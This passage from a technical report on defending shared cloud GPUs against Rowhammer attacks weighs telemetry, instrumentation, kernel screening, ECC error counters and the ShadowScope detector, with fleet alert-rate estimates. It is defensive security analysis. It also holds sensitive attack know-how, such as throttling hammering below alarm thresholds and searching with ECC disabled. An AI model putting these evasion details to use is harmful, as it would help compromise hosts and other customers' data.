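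One recent NVIDIA product, the GH200, has counters that track heavily used regions of memory, though not to detect Rowhammer. It joins a CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module, and the GPU can read the CPU's memory directly. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studies the counters that track how often the GPU does so. By default, after 256 accesses to a 64-kilobyte page, the hardware notifies the driver, which moves the page into the GPU's own memory to speed up later reads.

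This access counting resembles a hammering detector because it raises an alert when accesses to a region reach a threshold. But it counts accesses rather than row activations, and it covers the CPU's memory, whereas the published attacks target the GPU's. It also counts by 64-kilobyte page, and each page is 32 times the size of a row on the A6000. The hardware has a limited pool of counters, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that it stops tracking a page once programs have touched some 360 to 380 others. An attacker could therefore stop it from tracking a heavily used page by reading many other pages.

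### Sampling the attacker's time slice

With time-slicing, the attacker and the model can appear in separate readings, but the comparison with the model's traffic assumes that they share one. If DCGM takes a reading every 100 milliseconds, each of the attacker's 250-millisecond slices contains at least one full reading with none of the model's activity.

GPUHammer would produce an unusual combination of readings. DCGM would report engine activity close to 100%, because a GPU kernel is running throughout. Core activity would be only about 1%, since the attack's 24 threads occupy one of roughly 80 cores, and memory activity would be about 0.1%. On the T4 card that NVIDIA uses as an example, the hardware can collect these three metrics together. On other cards, DCGM may have to alternate between groups of metrics, which NVIDIA warns produces zeros at high sampling rates. An operator would need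 to check whether their card has this problem, because a false zero for memory activity would look much like hammering.

Nsight Systems takes about 2,500 readings per slice at its default rate. It can also record when the GPU switches between programs, so the operator could match readings to slices. On the A6000's chip family, it can also report the shared cache's hit rate. Hammering works only when its reads miss the cache, so a slice with low traffic and almost no cache hits would be more suspicious than one with low traffic alone.

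This combination is only a weak sign of an attack. A badly written program that uses one core and mostly waits for memory would produce similar readings, as would a benchmark that measures memory latency. Ineffective use is common enough that NVIDIA's documentation describes core activity below 50% as a likely sign of it. An attacker could also run harmless calculations on the other cores to make the readings look normal. After measuring how often ordinary jobs produce the combination, an operator might use it to choose which customers' programs to examine more closely, but it would be a poor reason to stop a job automatically.

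### Who may read the counters

Many operators cannot give every monitoring program access to the performance counters, because the counters also reveal what other users are doing. In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) ran a spy program with ordinary user rights beside a victim's program on NVIDIA GPUs. They reconstructed the structure of the victim's neural network from the counter values the spy read. They also identified websites a user visited, because the browser used the GPU to draw the pages. *NVBleed* (2025) cites eight earlier works that found such leaks through GPU counters.

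NVIDIA responded by blocking ordinary users from reading the counters. The restriction began with Linux driver version 418.43, according to NVIDIA's help page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*. It applies to CUPTI, Nsight and DCGM's profiling metrics. CUPTI's sampling mode returns a permission error to users without access, according to NVIDIA's *pm sampling*.

Naghibijouybari and colleagues had instead proposed limiting how often programs could query the counters or how precise the readings were. NVIDIA's choice is better for detecting hammering because an operator with administrator rights still gets the full readings, whereas slower or coarser counters would have made detection harder for everyone.

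Administrator rights are more than a monitor needs, though. NVIDIA's instructions for DCGM Exporter start its container with `SYS_ADMIN`, a broad Linux privilege, so an intruder who broke into the monitor would gain far more than GPU readings. Drivers from version R610 onwards offer narrower permissions, including `profiler-device` for counters covering the whole card and `profiler-context` for a program's own context only. An operator could give the monitoring account `profiler-device` and customers at most `profiler-context`. The operator should also check that an older driver setting, `NVreg_RestrictProfilingToAdminUsers`, is not 0, because that value lets every user read all the counters regardless of the newer permissions.

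Restricting access to a GPU's counters does not stop every leak. In PAGE404, the spy program did not need permission to read the GH200's access counters, because it measured whether and how quickly its own pages moved, which depended on what other users were doing. Nazaraliyev and colleagues could identify which language model another customer was running and estimate the number of tokens it processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. This worked even between Multi-Instance GPU partitions. NVIDIA replied that the leak was coarse and that the company did not consider it a security issue. Anyone who adds new counters to detect hammering would have to check whether customers could learn about each other from the counters' side effects.

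### AMD and Google accelerators

Telemetry from other chip makers has similar limits. Omnia lists utilization percentages for the compute units and memory controller of AMD GPUs. AMD's *XGMI, PCIe, and SDMA metrics sampling and monitoring* describes a profiler that samples traffic between GPU and host and the use of the engines that copy data. The profiler reports the copy engines' use as one figure for all processes on a GPU, so an operator could not tell which customer was responsible. Neither source lists a count of row activations. Google gives customers of its TPUs (the AI chips it designs and rents out) utilization figures for computing and memory bandwidth, but these average over far too much memory to reveal a single busy bank. The bit flips described so far all occurred on NVIDIA cards, so their activation counts and refresh windows may not apply to AMD or Google hardware.

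### Recording individual memory accesses

If the counters are too coarse, an operator could try to record individual memory accesses. Several tools do this by instrumentation, which means adding instructions to a GPU kernel to record what it does.

NVBit, from NVIDIA's researchers, rewrites a GPU kernel's machine code before it runs and needs no source code. A tool built with it can record the address of each memory access and whether it was a read or a write. Neutrino, presented at the OSDI conference in 2025, inserts small probes into a kernel's assembly code that can record times as well as addresses. It supports both NVIDIA and AMD cards.

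Some newer tools build on eBPF, a Linux technology that lets administrators run small, checked programs at chosen points inside the operating-system kernel. The simplest run only on the host computer and record events such as GPU kernel launches and memory allocations. They add little overhead, but they don't show which addresses a GPU kernel reads while it runs. Research systems such as eGPU (2025) insert eBPF programs into the GPU code itself, which makes them comparable to Neutrino.

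The slowdown depends mainly on how many instructions carry a probe and how much each probe records. Recording when each block of threads starts and ends adds little work, but recording every memory access adds far more. At 768 gigabytes per second, the A6000 moves 24 billion 32-byte pieces every second. Storing an eight-byte address for each would produce 192 gigabytes of records per second, which is a quarter of the card's memory bandwidth and about six times what its connection to the host can carry. A tool can compress these records considerably when neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, but tracing every memory access while a language model is serving is still impractical.

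The operator trusts the model's kernels, so it could instrument only the other customer's kernels, and only the reads that bypass the caches. Instead of recording addresses, each probe could increment a counter for the region of memory being read. With one four-byte counter for every two kilobytes of the card's 48 gigabytes, the table would take up about 100 megabytes. The probes would still slow down the customer's program, and someone would have to measure by how much.

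The slowdown might even help in this case. If the probes made every read take a third longer, GPUHammer would no longer flip even the weakest cell that Lin and colleagues found on the A6000. To stop GPUThor, the probes would have to slow it about ninefold. Customers running ordinary programs would hardly accept that, so an operator could not rely on the slowdown to defend against every hammering pattern.

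Instrumentation has other limits:

- **Addresses.** The tools record virtual addresses, the ones that a program uses. Lin and colleagues note that NVIDIA hides the corresponding physical addresses even from privileged software. An operator would have to map addresses to banks by timing reads, as the attackers do. Without such a map, a detector can count how often a program reads one address but cannot tell which reads open the same row.
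- **Control.** NVBit loads into the process that it instruments. A customer who controls their own container could start a process without it. The operator would have to enforce instrumentation somewhere the customer cannot reach, such as the driver on the host.
- **Page tables.** A record of all writes would not expose an attacker who had corrupted the page tables, because the virtual addresses in it would look entirely normal.

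For these reasons, tracing seems better suited to a test machine or a brief investigation than to permanent monitoring. An operator who noticed the odd combination of readings described earlier could move the customer's program to a separate card and trace it there. The move would remove the risk to the model's weights during the investigation, because the program and the model would no longer share memory, but it would not protect the host from a page-table attack.

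### Screening GPU kernels before launch

An operator can also inspect a GPU kernel before it starts. The code is either machine code for a particular chip or PTX, a portable assembly language that the driver translates. NVIDIA supplies tools that turn the machine code into readable instructions. Inspection happens once per kernel, so it does not slow the running program, and it could in principle stop an attack before the first row activation.

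Screening works best when the operator supplies all the code. Serving software for language models uses a finite set of GPU kernels, so the operator can keep a list of their fingerprints and refuse to launch anything else. A customer who only sends prompts never needs to launch a new kernel. If an intruder took over the serving software and tried to start a hammering program, its fingerprint would not be on the list. The main difficulty is that some serving software compiles new kernels while it runs, to suit the size of a request. The operator would have to compile these kernels in advance or approve the compiler's output automatically, and automatic approval might let an intruder misuse the compiler.

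For customers who run their own programs, a list of approved kernels would defeat the purpose of renting a GPU. The operator could instead search for suspicious code, such as the cache-clearing instruction that three of the published attacks use. But ordinary programs can also use this instruction to discard temporary results without first writing them back to memory, and an attacker may not need it.

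More fundamentally, the code does not determine which rows a program will open. A hammering kernel can be a short loop that reads from a list of addresses that the program supplies at run time. With a different list, the same loop is an ordinary lookup or a latency benchmark, so a screener that examines only the code would have to allow both uses or reject both. Customers can also generate code while their program runs, so the operator would have to inspect every kernel at launch as well as uploaded files.

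Screening could still limit the slowdown from tracing. An operator could search every customer kernel for the cache-clearing instruction and for reads that avoid the cache, and add probes only where it finds them. Most programs would then run at full speed. The few with such instructions would slow down, and the probes could count how often those programs read the same memory locations. An attacker who cleared the cache with ordinary reads would escape this filter, but the extra reads would leave time for fewer activations of the aggressor rows. Researchers could test whether enough would remain to flip a bit on an A6000.

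## Memory-error counters under attack and in normal operation

Hammering barely changes a card's activity readings, but the bit flips it causes leave records if error-correcting code (ECC) is on. The card counts the errors that ECC corrects, the driver logs the ones it cannot correct, and NVIDIA's tools show when spare memory rows have replaced faulty ones. The best evidence on these records during an attack comes from Lin and colleagues, who ran GPUThor on an RTX A6000 with ECC enabled.

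### One uncorrectable error an hour

The team searched four banks of the card, which took about a day per bank for each pattern of test data. They recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one case of silent corruption. That is 23.5 uncorrectable errors per bank, or about one an hour. CyberInsider gives one every two hours, but the paper's counts support the higher rate. The team estimates that the A5000, whose memory bits flip more easily, would have an uncorrectable error every 20 minutes.

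After each of these errors, the A6000 is unusable until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues assume that a reset takes 0.3 hours and calculate that an attacker could keep the machine out of service 22.7% of the time, or about five and a half hours a day. Recovery can take much longer. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes an uncorrectable error on an H100 that kept a server from accepting new jobs for 19 hours. If every recovery took that long, one error a day would keep a server idle most of the time.

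The errors also use up spare memory. After an uncorrectable error, the card retires the affected row and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares, so on the ninth uncorrectable error in a bank, the card sets a row-remapping failure flag. The A6000 reached this point within 18 hours.

NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, which sets out when customers can return faulty cards, accepts the flag as grounds for a replacement once the company's diagnostic tool has validated it. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could hammer their own card to get a new one. It is unclear whether the diagnostic tool can distinguish a hammered card from a worn one. If it can't, operators cannot rely on it to rule out an attack.

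### What the operator sees after one, two and three flips

Lin and colleagues inferred from the errors that ECC on these cards protects data in 16-byte blocks, each with one byte of check bits. What the operator sees depends on how many bits flip in the same block.

After one flip, ECC repairs the data and the corrected-error count goes up by one. The driver does not log where the error was, so the operator learns only that a bit somewhere on the card was wrong. Any user can read this count with `nvidia-smi`, so an attacker can use it to check whether the hammering works. Hiding the count from customers would not help much, because attackers can also detect corrections by timing their own programs. A test kernel that normally finished in 4.5 milliseconds took 7.6 milliseconds when ECC corrected an error during the run.

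After two flips in one block, several things happen in quick succession:

1. A program reads the block, and ECC finds an error that it cannot repair.
2. ECC changes some bits anyway. The 94 uncorrectable errors left between 2 and 13 wrong bits each, about five on average.
3. For up to 10 milliseconds, GPU kernels keep running and can use the wrong data.
4. The driver stops all GPU kernels. The system log gives the location of the error, to the byte.
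5. Someone resets the card, and the row remapping takes effect.

Two bit flips that are close together can still fall into different ECC blocks. ECC then corrects both, and the operator sees only a higher count of corrected errors.

The campaign's single case of silent corruption began with three bit flips in one block. ECC wrongly flipped a fourth bit instead of correcting them, which left the program working with four wrong bits. The GPU kernel did not crash, and nothing triggered row remapping. The card treated the event as a corrected error, which leaves some trace, but the operator cannot distinguish it from a successful repair.

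### How well the counters would reveal an attack

Lin and colleagues suggest that administrators watch for sudden increases in corrected errors and row remapping. They leave detailed investigation to future work, so nobody has yet measured a true-positive or false-positive rate for this method. Their other results allow a rough estimate of how strong the signal would be.

With ECC off, GPUThor flipped about 14,300 bits per bank on the A6000. If ECC corrected each of these flips once during a day-long search, the corrected-error count would rise by about 600 an hour, or ten a minute. An alarm set at 100 corrected errors in an hour would then go off after about ten minutes, usually well before the first uncorrectable error, because there would be about 600 corrected errors for each uncorrectable one. The actual count could be higher, since a search may flip the same weak cell many times.

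One limit of the proposal, acknowledged in the paper, is that silent corruption does not trigger row remapping. This matters less if the attacker hammers without first locating suitable bits. In the campaign, 94 uncorrectable errors accompanied the single silent one, so such an attacker would probably crash the card dozens of times before causing silent corruption. But the team also found a way to locate bits that would flip together by flipping them one at a time, which avoids uncorrectable errors during the search. An operator who monitored only row remapping would miss this search, although it still causes corrected errors.

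The corrected-error count also becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops rising. At 600 errors an hour, it would reach 3,000 in five hours. An alarm would have plenty of time to go off before then, but an operator who started monitoring later might see a high, steady number and conclude that the card was quiet. Operators should record the count regularly from the start and assume the counter no longer works once it reaches the thousands. They should also store the readings on another machine, because this count resets to zero when the driver reloads.

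An attacker who knew the threshold could hammer more slowly to stay below it. With a threshold of 100 errors an hour, they would have to slow down about sixfold, and the four-day search would take 24 days. With a threshold of ten an hour, it would take about eight months. They could make up for the delay by searching many cards at once, since only one search needs to succeed. Adding up each customer's errors across all their cards would make this harder.

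Monitoring memory-error counters does not work if customers can change the settings. An attacker can search for weak memory cells with ECC off, which leaves the counters at zero, and those cells will still be weak when ECC is on again. A customer with administrator rights over the card may also be able to alter its records. During their campaign, Lin and colleagues rewrote information stored on the card to prevent row remapping. On servers that customers control completely, the operator needs a way to check the card that does not depend on the customer's software. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* describes checking the ECC setting through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server's main board.

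### When an alarm would still help

The time available for a response differs enormously between the stages of an attack on an A6000 with ECC on:

| Stage | Duration | What the records show | What an alarm could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful search for usable flips | About 4 days | Corrected errors | Remove the customer days before the takeover |
| Alternative search that uses up a bank's spare rows | Up to 18 hours | Nine uncorrectable errors and a failure flag | Stop the attack at any of the resets |
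| Final attack on the page tables | Under 2 minutes | Perhaps nothing until the end | Very little |
| From an uncorrectable error to the end of the GPU kernel | About 10 milliseconds | An error message in the system log | Start an investigation afterwards |

The four-day search is the best opportunity to detect the attack. An operator who checked the corrected-error counts just once a day would probably notice it in time. ECC provides these counts and also makes the attack about 5,000 times slower. With ECC off, the complete attack takes only 1.1 minutes.

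The faster search uses up all the spare rows in a bank, after which further errors in that bank can't be remapped and the attacker can reproduce them. The search only works if the operator resets the card after every uncorrectable error. An operator who investigated after the second or third crash would stop it, but an automatic repair system might not. Meta's *row_remap*, a health check for large GPU fleets, looks for pending or failed remappings and reports them as memory defects that require a reset or a replacement. That is sensible for worn hardware, but if the system resets the card and returns it to the same customer, the attacker can continue.

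There may be nothing to notice during the final attack, because the attacker already knows which cells to hammer. A silent triple flip would add perhaps one corrected error to the count. A double flip causes an uncorrectable error, but only at the moment the attacker gains access to memory. Lin and colleagues then needed less than 1 millisecond to obtain administrator rights on the host computer, while reading the error count with `nvidia-smi` took them 178 milliseconds. Even if NVIDIA changed the driver to stop GPU kernels after 2 milliseconds instead of 10, this attack would still have enough time.

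An alarm raised after an uncorrectable error can limit the damage. An attacker who has gained administrator rights keeps them after the GPU kernel crashes, even if the card is reset. If an unknown customer's program was running when the error occurred, the operator should assume that the customer may control the host. It would be safest to take the machine out of service and reinstall its software from a clean copy before anybody else uses it.

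The double-flip attack works only if the host's IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device such as a GPU can access. Lin and colleagues say it is often off by default on Ubuntu Linux. With the IOMMU on, they could still take over the host through the silent triple flip, which doesn't crash the GPU kernel and so gives the attacker time for a longer method. The IOMMU therefore blocks the version of the attack that causes an obvious error, but not the one that barely appears in the error records. An operator who turns it on should rely more on corrected errors and less on crashes to detect attacks.

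### NVIDIA's advice in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2025) responded to customers who had asked whether Rowhammer affected their GPUs. It appeared on July 9 and referred to the GPUHammer research, according to The Register's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (2025). The main advice at the time was to turn on ECC, which takes a single `nvidia-smi` command (The Hacker News, 2025). NVIDIA calls this setting system-level ECC, or SYS-ECC, to distinguish it from the on-die ECC inside some newer memory chips. TechSpot reported that Hopper and Blackwell cards with on-die ECC turn it on automatically.

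GPUThor made that advice insufficient. As OSG summarized the August 2026 notice, NVIDIA now recommends several measures together:

- Turn on SYS-ECC on every GPU that supports it.
- Turn on the host's IOMMU and check that it really restricts the GPU.
- Use data-centre products where security matters most.
- Monitor memory errors, resets and row remapping.
- Review which customers share GPUs and how well the system separates them.

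OSG adds that SYS-ECC is not a complete defence by itself and that a driver update alone will not solve the problem. It also repeats NVIDIA's statement that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the path to the host. That statement fits the attack through double flips but seems too optimistic for the silent attack. TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports the researchers' stricter advice that customers who don't trust each other should not share a physical GPU.

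The OSG summary lists the right records to monitor but gives no thresholds. Operators have to choose their own, which requires knowing how often healthy cards report errors.

### What ECC costs

ECC on the A6000 stores two bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data, an overhead of 6.25%. On a 48-gigabyte card, the operator loses 3 gigabytes that could have held model weights or customers' conversations.

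If ECC slows cards by 3% to 10%, an operator with 1,000 fully used cards would need roughly 30 to 100 more to serve the same number of requests. This is a considerable expense for an operator who turns on ECC only for its error counters. But an operator who already uses ECC to protect against attacks and ordinary memory faults gets the counts at no extra cost.

Stronger error-correcting codes (ECC) could correct more flips per block. Lin and colleagues mention Chipkill, a type of ECC that better resists multi-bit errors, but warn that stronger protection may use more memory and bandwidth. A stronger code would also change the signals available for detecting attacks, since some errors that now crash the card would be counted as corrected errors.

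### Memory errors in healthy fleets

The most useful field data come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Cui and colleagues analysed the logs of its 448 A100s over 895 days and of its 608 H100s, which are part of GH200 modules, over 146 days. The logs cover a total of 11.7 million GPU-hours. Researchers and students from across the United States used both groups of GPUs for a wide mix of scientific and AI programs.

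Uncorrectable memory errors were rare in normal operation. The A100s had 34, or one per 283,271 GPU-hours, and the H100s had 24, or one per 88,768. At those rates, a single A100 would average about 32 years between errors and a single H100 about ten, whereas GPUThor caused one an hour on the A6000.

The H100s' higher rate is mostly due to their larger memory. Each has 96 gigabytes, compared with 40 on these A100s. Per gigabyte, the H100s had about a third more errors. Cui and colleagues suggest that the lower signalling voltage and taller memory stacks, which are harder to cool, may also contribute, but they did not test this.

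The team counted as uncorrectable both double-bit errors (two flips in one block) and repeated single-bit errors at the same address, which trigger row remapping on these cards. They inferred the number of repeated single-bit errors by subtracting the double-bit errors from all remapping attempts. Double-bit errors made up only one of the 34 uncorrectable errors on the A100s, but 17 of the 24 on the H100s.

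NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* confirms that corrected errors can also lead to remapping, while Lin and colleagues describe remapping on the A6000 only after uncorrectable errors. If repeated single flips at one address cause remapping on a particular card, even an attacker's careful search for bit flips might leave permanent traces that could help with detection. An operator could find out whether this happens by checking for cards in the fleet that have remapped rows but no record of an uncorrectable error.

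The study cannot provide a normal rate for corrected errors, the most useful signal, because Delta's logs do not include individual ones. How often a healthy card would have 10 or 100 of them in an hour is therefore unknown. The cards do count corrected errors, so an operator could start collecting the numbers now.

The A100 and H100 also use a different type of memory from the cards on which researchers have flipped bits. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), by the same team, also covers Delta's A40s. These have 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, like the A6000, so they would be a better basis for the thresholds.

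### Alerts in a fleet of 1,000 GPUs

A fleet of 1,000 GPUs that runs all year accumulates 8.76 million GPU-hours. If its cards failed as often as Delta's, and nobody attacked them, different alarm rules would produce the following numbers of alerts:

| Event that raises an alert | Events on Delta (A100 / H100) | Alerts per year, 1,000 A100s | Alerts per year, 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to an invalid address (Xid 31) | 8,863 / 1,737 | 8,100 | 7,100 |
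| Any uncorrectable memory error | 34 / 24 | 31 | 99 |
| Double-bit error (Xid 48) | 1 / 17 | 1 | 70 |
| Failed row remapping | 0 / 8 | 0 | 33 |

Xid 31 would be useless as an alarm by itself, because ordinary programming mistakes also cause it and the operator would get about 20 alerts a day.

An alert for every uncorrectable error is much more practical. Even at the H100 rate, this would produce about two alerts a week, and each of those cards needs attention anyway. The extra work is checking which customers were using the card and perhaps reinstalling the host. If the fleet suffered one attack a year, between one in 32 and one in 100 alerts would come from an attack. An alert would therefore justify checking the logs, but it would be a poor reason to accuse a customer.

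At Delta's error rates per gigabyte, 48-gigabyte cards such as the A6000 would produce between 37 and 49 alerts a year, if GDDR6 fails about as often as high-bandwidth memory.

A stricter rule could require two uncorrectable errors on the same card within 24 hours. GPUThor would usually trigger this rule within a few hours of hammering, plus the time for a reset. If natural errors were independent, the chance of a second error on the same H100 within a day would be 24 / 88,768, or about 0.03%. At 99 errors a year, the rule would then produce one false alert about every 37 years.

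Real errors are not independent, because a damaged card keeps producing them. Delta's H100s had eight failed remappings, which Cui and colleagues attribute to a lack of spare rows. The 16 successful remappings in the same period would have used up the spare rows in only two banks. Unless the cards had already used many spares, a few bad cards must have caused most of the errors. The operators replaced two H100s because of uncorrectable errors and failed remappings. If all eight failures came within a day of another error on the same card, the stricter rule would raise at least 33 alerts a year in a fleet of 1,000 H100s, about a thousand times as many as calculated for independent errors. If the two replaced cards were responsible for all of these alerts, grouping them by card would reduce the number to about eight a year.

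These rates are rough because they are based on a few dozen events. For example, the A100s had no failed remappings, but the true rate could still be up to about three a year in a fleet of 1,000. New installations will also produce more alerts. Critical errors of all kinds were about ten times as frequent on Delta before it entered regular operation, while staff were still replacing faulty parts. A threshold based on the first few weeks would be too high for later years.

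A single fault can produce the same log message many times, so a monitor that counted every message would raise far more alerts than one that merged repeats. Cui and colleagues counted identical messages from one GPU as one error if they came within five seconds of each other.

An operator can set the alert threshold for corrected errors by deciding how many false alerts they are willing to handle. One false alert a week in a fleet of 1,000 cards is one per 168,000 card-hours. After collecting hourly counts for a few months, the operator could choose the threshold that healthy cards exceed about that often. A threshold well below 600 corrected errors an hour would catch GPUThor at full speed. If worn cards often produced thousands of corrected errors in an hour, the count alone would not be enough to identify an attack.

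### Telling an attack from a worn card

The location of the errors gives a first hint about what caused an alert. The A6000's memory has about 384 banks, so two random errors would fall in the same bank only about once in 384 cases. Several errors in one bank therefore probably have a common cause. It could be hammering, since an attacker searching for bits to flip works through one bank for many hours, but it could also be a defect in that bank.

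The rows within the bank are more informative, because an attacker's search moves from row to row and should produce errors in many of them, while a single bad cell produces errors at one address. Most of the A100 errors on Delta were repeats at the same address. But a failing circuit that serves a whole bank can also cause errors in many rows, and an attacker who hammers one known weak cell will cause them at a single address.

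Corrected errors can't be compared this way because only uncorrectable errors come with a location. The operator can get some information from NVML's row-remapping histogram, which Meta uses in its health check and which groups banks by the number of spare rows they have left. A bank that goes from eight spares to none in a day deserves an investigation whatever the cause. According to NVIDIA, the third remapping attempt in a bank makes a Blackwell card replace a whole memory channel if it has a spare one, so the pattern may look different on those cards.

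Errors are stronger evidence of an attack when they are linked to one customer, especially across several cards. Worn hardware should not cause errors that follow a customer from card to card. Suppose a customer uses 2% of a fleet's GPU-hours, and three uncorrectable errors occur on three different cards, all while that customer's programs are running. If the errors were unrelated to the customer, the probability of this would be 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or eight in a million. With 50 such customers, the probability of this happening to any one of them would be about four in 10,000.

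The log can also lead the operator to blame the wrong customer. ECC checks a block of memory when a program reads it, so a flipped bit in a model's weights may cause an error during the model's time slice, not the attacker's. On an A100 or H100, the driver then tries to stop only the programs that use the faulty memory, so it would stop the victim's program and let the attacker's continue. The operator should therefore check every customer who recently used the card, not just the one whose program is named in the error message.

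With time-slicing, the same few customers always share a card, so their histories may not be enough to tell them apart. The operator can then move the suspicious customer to an unused card of the same model, on a host with no other work, and run a memory test on the old card. If the errors stop on the old card and start on the new one, an attack is much more likely than a defect. If they continue on the old card after the customer has moved, that card is probably defective. The result is less clear if neither card shows errors. The attacker may have noticed the move and stopped, or the new card may have fewer weak cells, since even A6000s differ greatly from one another.

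The GPU's corrected-error count may give less early warning on newer memory, because on-die ECC may correct single-bit flips without adding them to the count. The first sign of an attack could then be a multi-bit error, and an operator could not simply apply a threshold set on A6000s to an H100.

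## ShadowScope: comparing performance counters with a trusted run

Memory-error counters increase only after a bit has flipped, and only if ECC is on. Performance counters record a program's activity from its first instruction, so a detector that uses them could detect an attack earlier. ShadowScope (Almusaddar et al., 2025) is one such detector, and it appears to be the only GPU detector with published true-positive and false-positive rates for hammering.

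ShadowScope monitors the program that the operator wants to protect, not the attacker's. It relies on a trusted GPU kernel producing similar counter readings on every run, so a large difference suggests interference. The detector therefore needs a reliable record of normal behaviour rather than a signature of a particular attack.

### From a trusted run to an alarm

The software version works in five steps:

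1. The operator runs each GPU kernel in safe conditions and stores its counter readings as a reference trace.
2. The operator adds a tiny marker kernel before and after each trusted kernel. The marker performs an atomic compare-and-swap, an indivisible operation that checks a value in memory and replaces it. Ordinary GPU programs rarely use this operation, so a spike in its counter shows where a segment starts or ends.
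3. While the program runs, a thread on the CPU repeatedly reads a group of counters through CUPTI.
4. The detector cuts the readings at the markers and compares each segment with its reference trace by cross-correlation. A correlation above 0.8 counts as a match.
5. After four mismatches in a row, the detector flags the kernel as compromised and stops it. It ignores shorter runs of mismatches.

The markers can also carry information such as the size of the input, which tells the detector which reference trace to use.

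Cross-correlation slides one trace along the other and looks for the best fit. Almusaddar and colleagues chose it because GPU traces often start late or differ in length. In its usual form, the correlation at a shift of *k* readings is

r(*k*) = Σ (x_t − x̄)(y_{t+k} − ȳ) / √(Σ (x_t − x̄)² × Σ (y_{t+k} − ȳ)²),

where x is the reference, y is the new trace, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The score is the highest r(*k*) over all shifts.

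This formula compares the shapes of the traces and ignores their levels. If an attack added the same number of memory reads to every counter reading, r would not change. An attack lowers the score only if its traffic fluctuates or it disturbs the timing of the protected program.

### The hammering test

The team tested hammering on a GeForce RTX 4060, a gaming card with Samsung GDDR6 memory. They protected seven programs from Rodinia, a benchmark suite for scientific and data-processing work, using four counters covering DRAM reads and read requests to the shared cache. For each program they recorded 100 reference traces, 100 normal traces and 100 traces during hammering. The hammering program cleared the shared cache with the same instruction as GPUHammer, then read from one bank thousands of times.

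ShadowScope detected every attack on six of the programs and 99 of 100 on the seventh. For six programs, the false-positive rate was between 1% and 4%. For the seventh, a data-compression program called huffman, it was 12%. The team also tested three other kinds of attack:

| Attack | Card | Protected programs | Average true-positive rate | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
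|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammering | RTX 4060 | 7 benchmarks | 100% | 4% | 12% |
| Slowing down memory | RTX 4060 | 7 benchmarks | 100% | 4% | 12% |
| Redirecting a program to the attacker's code | Tesla V100 | 7 benchmarks | 96% | 9% | 25% |
| Skipping layers of a neural network | Tesla V100 | 4 neural networks | 95% | 2% | 4% |

These percentages are approximate because there are only 100 traces per program. A detector that catches 100 attacks out of 100 could miss about 3% in the long run, and 12 false alarms in 100 are consistent with a true rate between 6% and 20%.

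The memory-slowdown attack clears the shared cache and then reads from random DRAM addresses. ShadowScope detected it with the same counters as hammering and at nearly the same rates. The counters therefore seem to react to unusual pressure on the cache and memory in general, so an operator could not tell from an alarm whether someone was hammering.

This is a serious problem because ShadowScope recorded its normal traces with only the benchmark running, so the test compared an otherwise quiet GPU with one under attack. On a shared GPU, a detector usually has to distinguish an attacker from a harmless customer who also uses the memory heavily. The 4% rate does not include any false alarms such a customer would cause.

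### Short kernels and busy neighbours

Almusaddar and colleagues attribute the false alarms on huffman to a shortage of data. Accuracy fell when CUPTI delivered fewer than 50 readings per kernel. The 25% rate in the table has a similar cause, since some of the fast programs in that test produced fewer than 20 readings.

With fewer readings, a harmless kernel's measured correlation with its reference is more likely to be low by chance. Suppose, as a simplification, that the true correlation is 0.9 and the readings vary independently. The measured correlation would then fall below 0.8 in about 6% of segments with 20 readings, 0.5% with 50 and 0.01% with 100.

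If 5% of harmless segments were mismatches and these were independent, four in a row would occur only about six times in a million. The published false-positive rate of 4% is far higher, which suggests that mismatches come in runs, perhaps because whatever disturbs one segment also disturbs the next.

The team also tested how other programs running at the same time affect the results. They recorded 20 traces of AlexNet, an image classifier, running alone and 20 more at each level of interference. They scored the similarity of the traces with dynamic time warping, which can stretch or compress one trace to fit another. A score of 1 would mean identical traces.

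| Running beside AlexNet | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.982 |
| Up to three more copies of AlexNet | 0.953 at the lowest |
| A simple vector-addition program | 0.897 at the lowest |

The paper describes ShadowScope as robust to noise based on these scores, but they are not detection rates, and the detector itself uses cross-correlation. A lightweight program also disturbed the trace more than three extra neural networks did, which makes the results less reassuring. The team acknowledges that the lower score could lead to more false alarms. They did not repeat the hammering test with a harmless program running alongside.

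### How much hammering could change the trace

The paper does not report that the hammering flipped any bits. The RTX 4060 is an Ada-generation card, and no published test on that generation has produced flips. Reading one bank thousands of times is also much less demanding than a successful attack, which needs more than ten thousand activations of a single row per refresh window. The near-perfect true-positive rate therefore applies to a program whose memory accesses resemble an attack's, and a real attack could be easier or harder to detect.

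Detection would probably be harder for an operator serving a language model. If the counters include the attacker's reads, and these fluctuate independently of the model's, their fluctuations would have to be 75% as large as the model's to reduce a perfect correlation to 0.8 (1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8). If the model's traffic varied by only 10 gigabytes per second, the attacker's would have to vary by 7.5. GPUHammer's total traffic is much less than that, at about 0.57 gigabytes per second.

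Hammering could still disturb the model indirectly by delaying its reads or pushing its data out of the cache. The benchmarks on the RTX 4060 may have been sensitive to this because they ran at the same time as the attack. With time-slicing, GPUHammer's 24 rows would occupy so little of the cache that they would barely affect the model when it next ran.

### When the attacker is another customer

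The counters would probably include none of the attacker's reads, because CUPTI covers only the profiler's own context and a second customer has a separate one. According to NVIDIA's CUPTI documentation, this holds for these counters even when several contexts are active, except for traffic on the links between GPUs.

Ordinary time-slicing could also disrupt the comparison. If another customer's turn begins in the middle of a segment, the trace contains a gap of up to 250 milliseconds, whether that customer is harmless or an attacker. Cross-correlation can correct for a late start but not for a gap in the middle.

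Profiling every customer's context would not solve this, because the operator has no trusted runs of customers' own programs. A customer could also supply a hammering program for the reference recording, and the detector would then classify hammering as normal.

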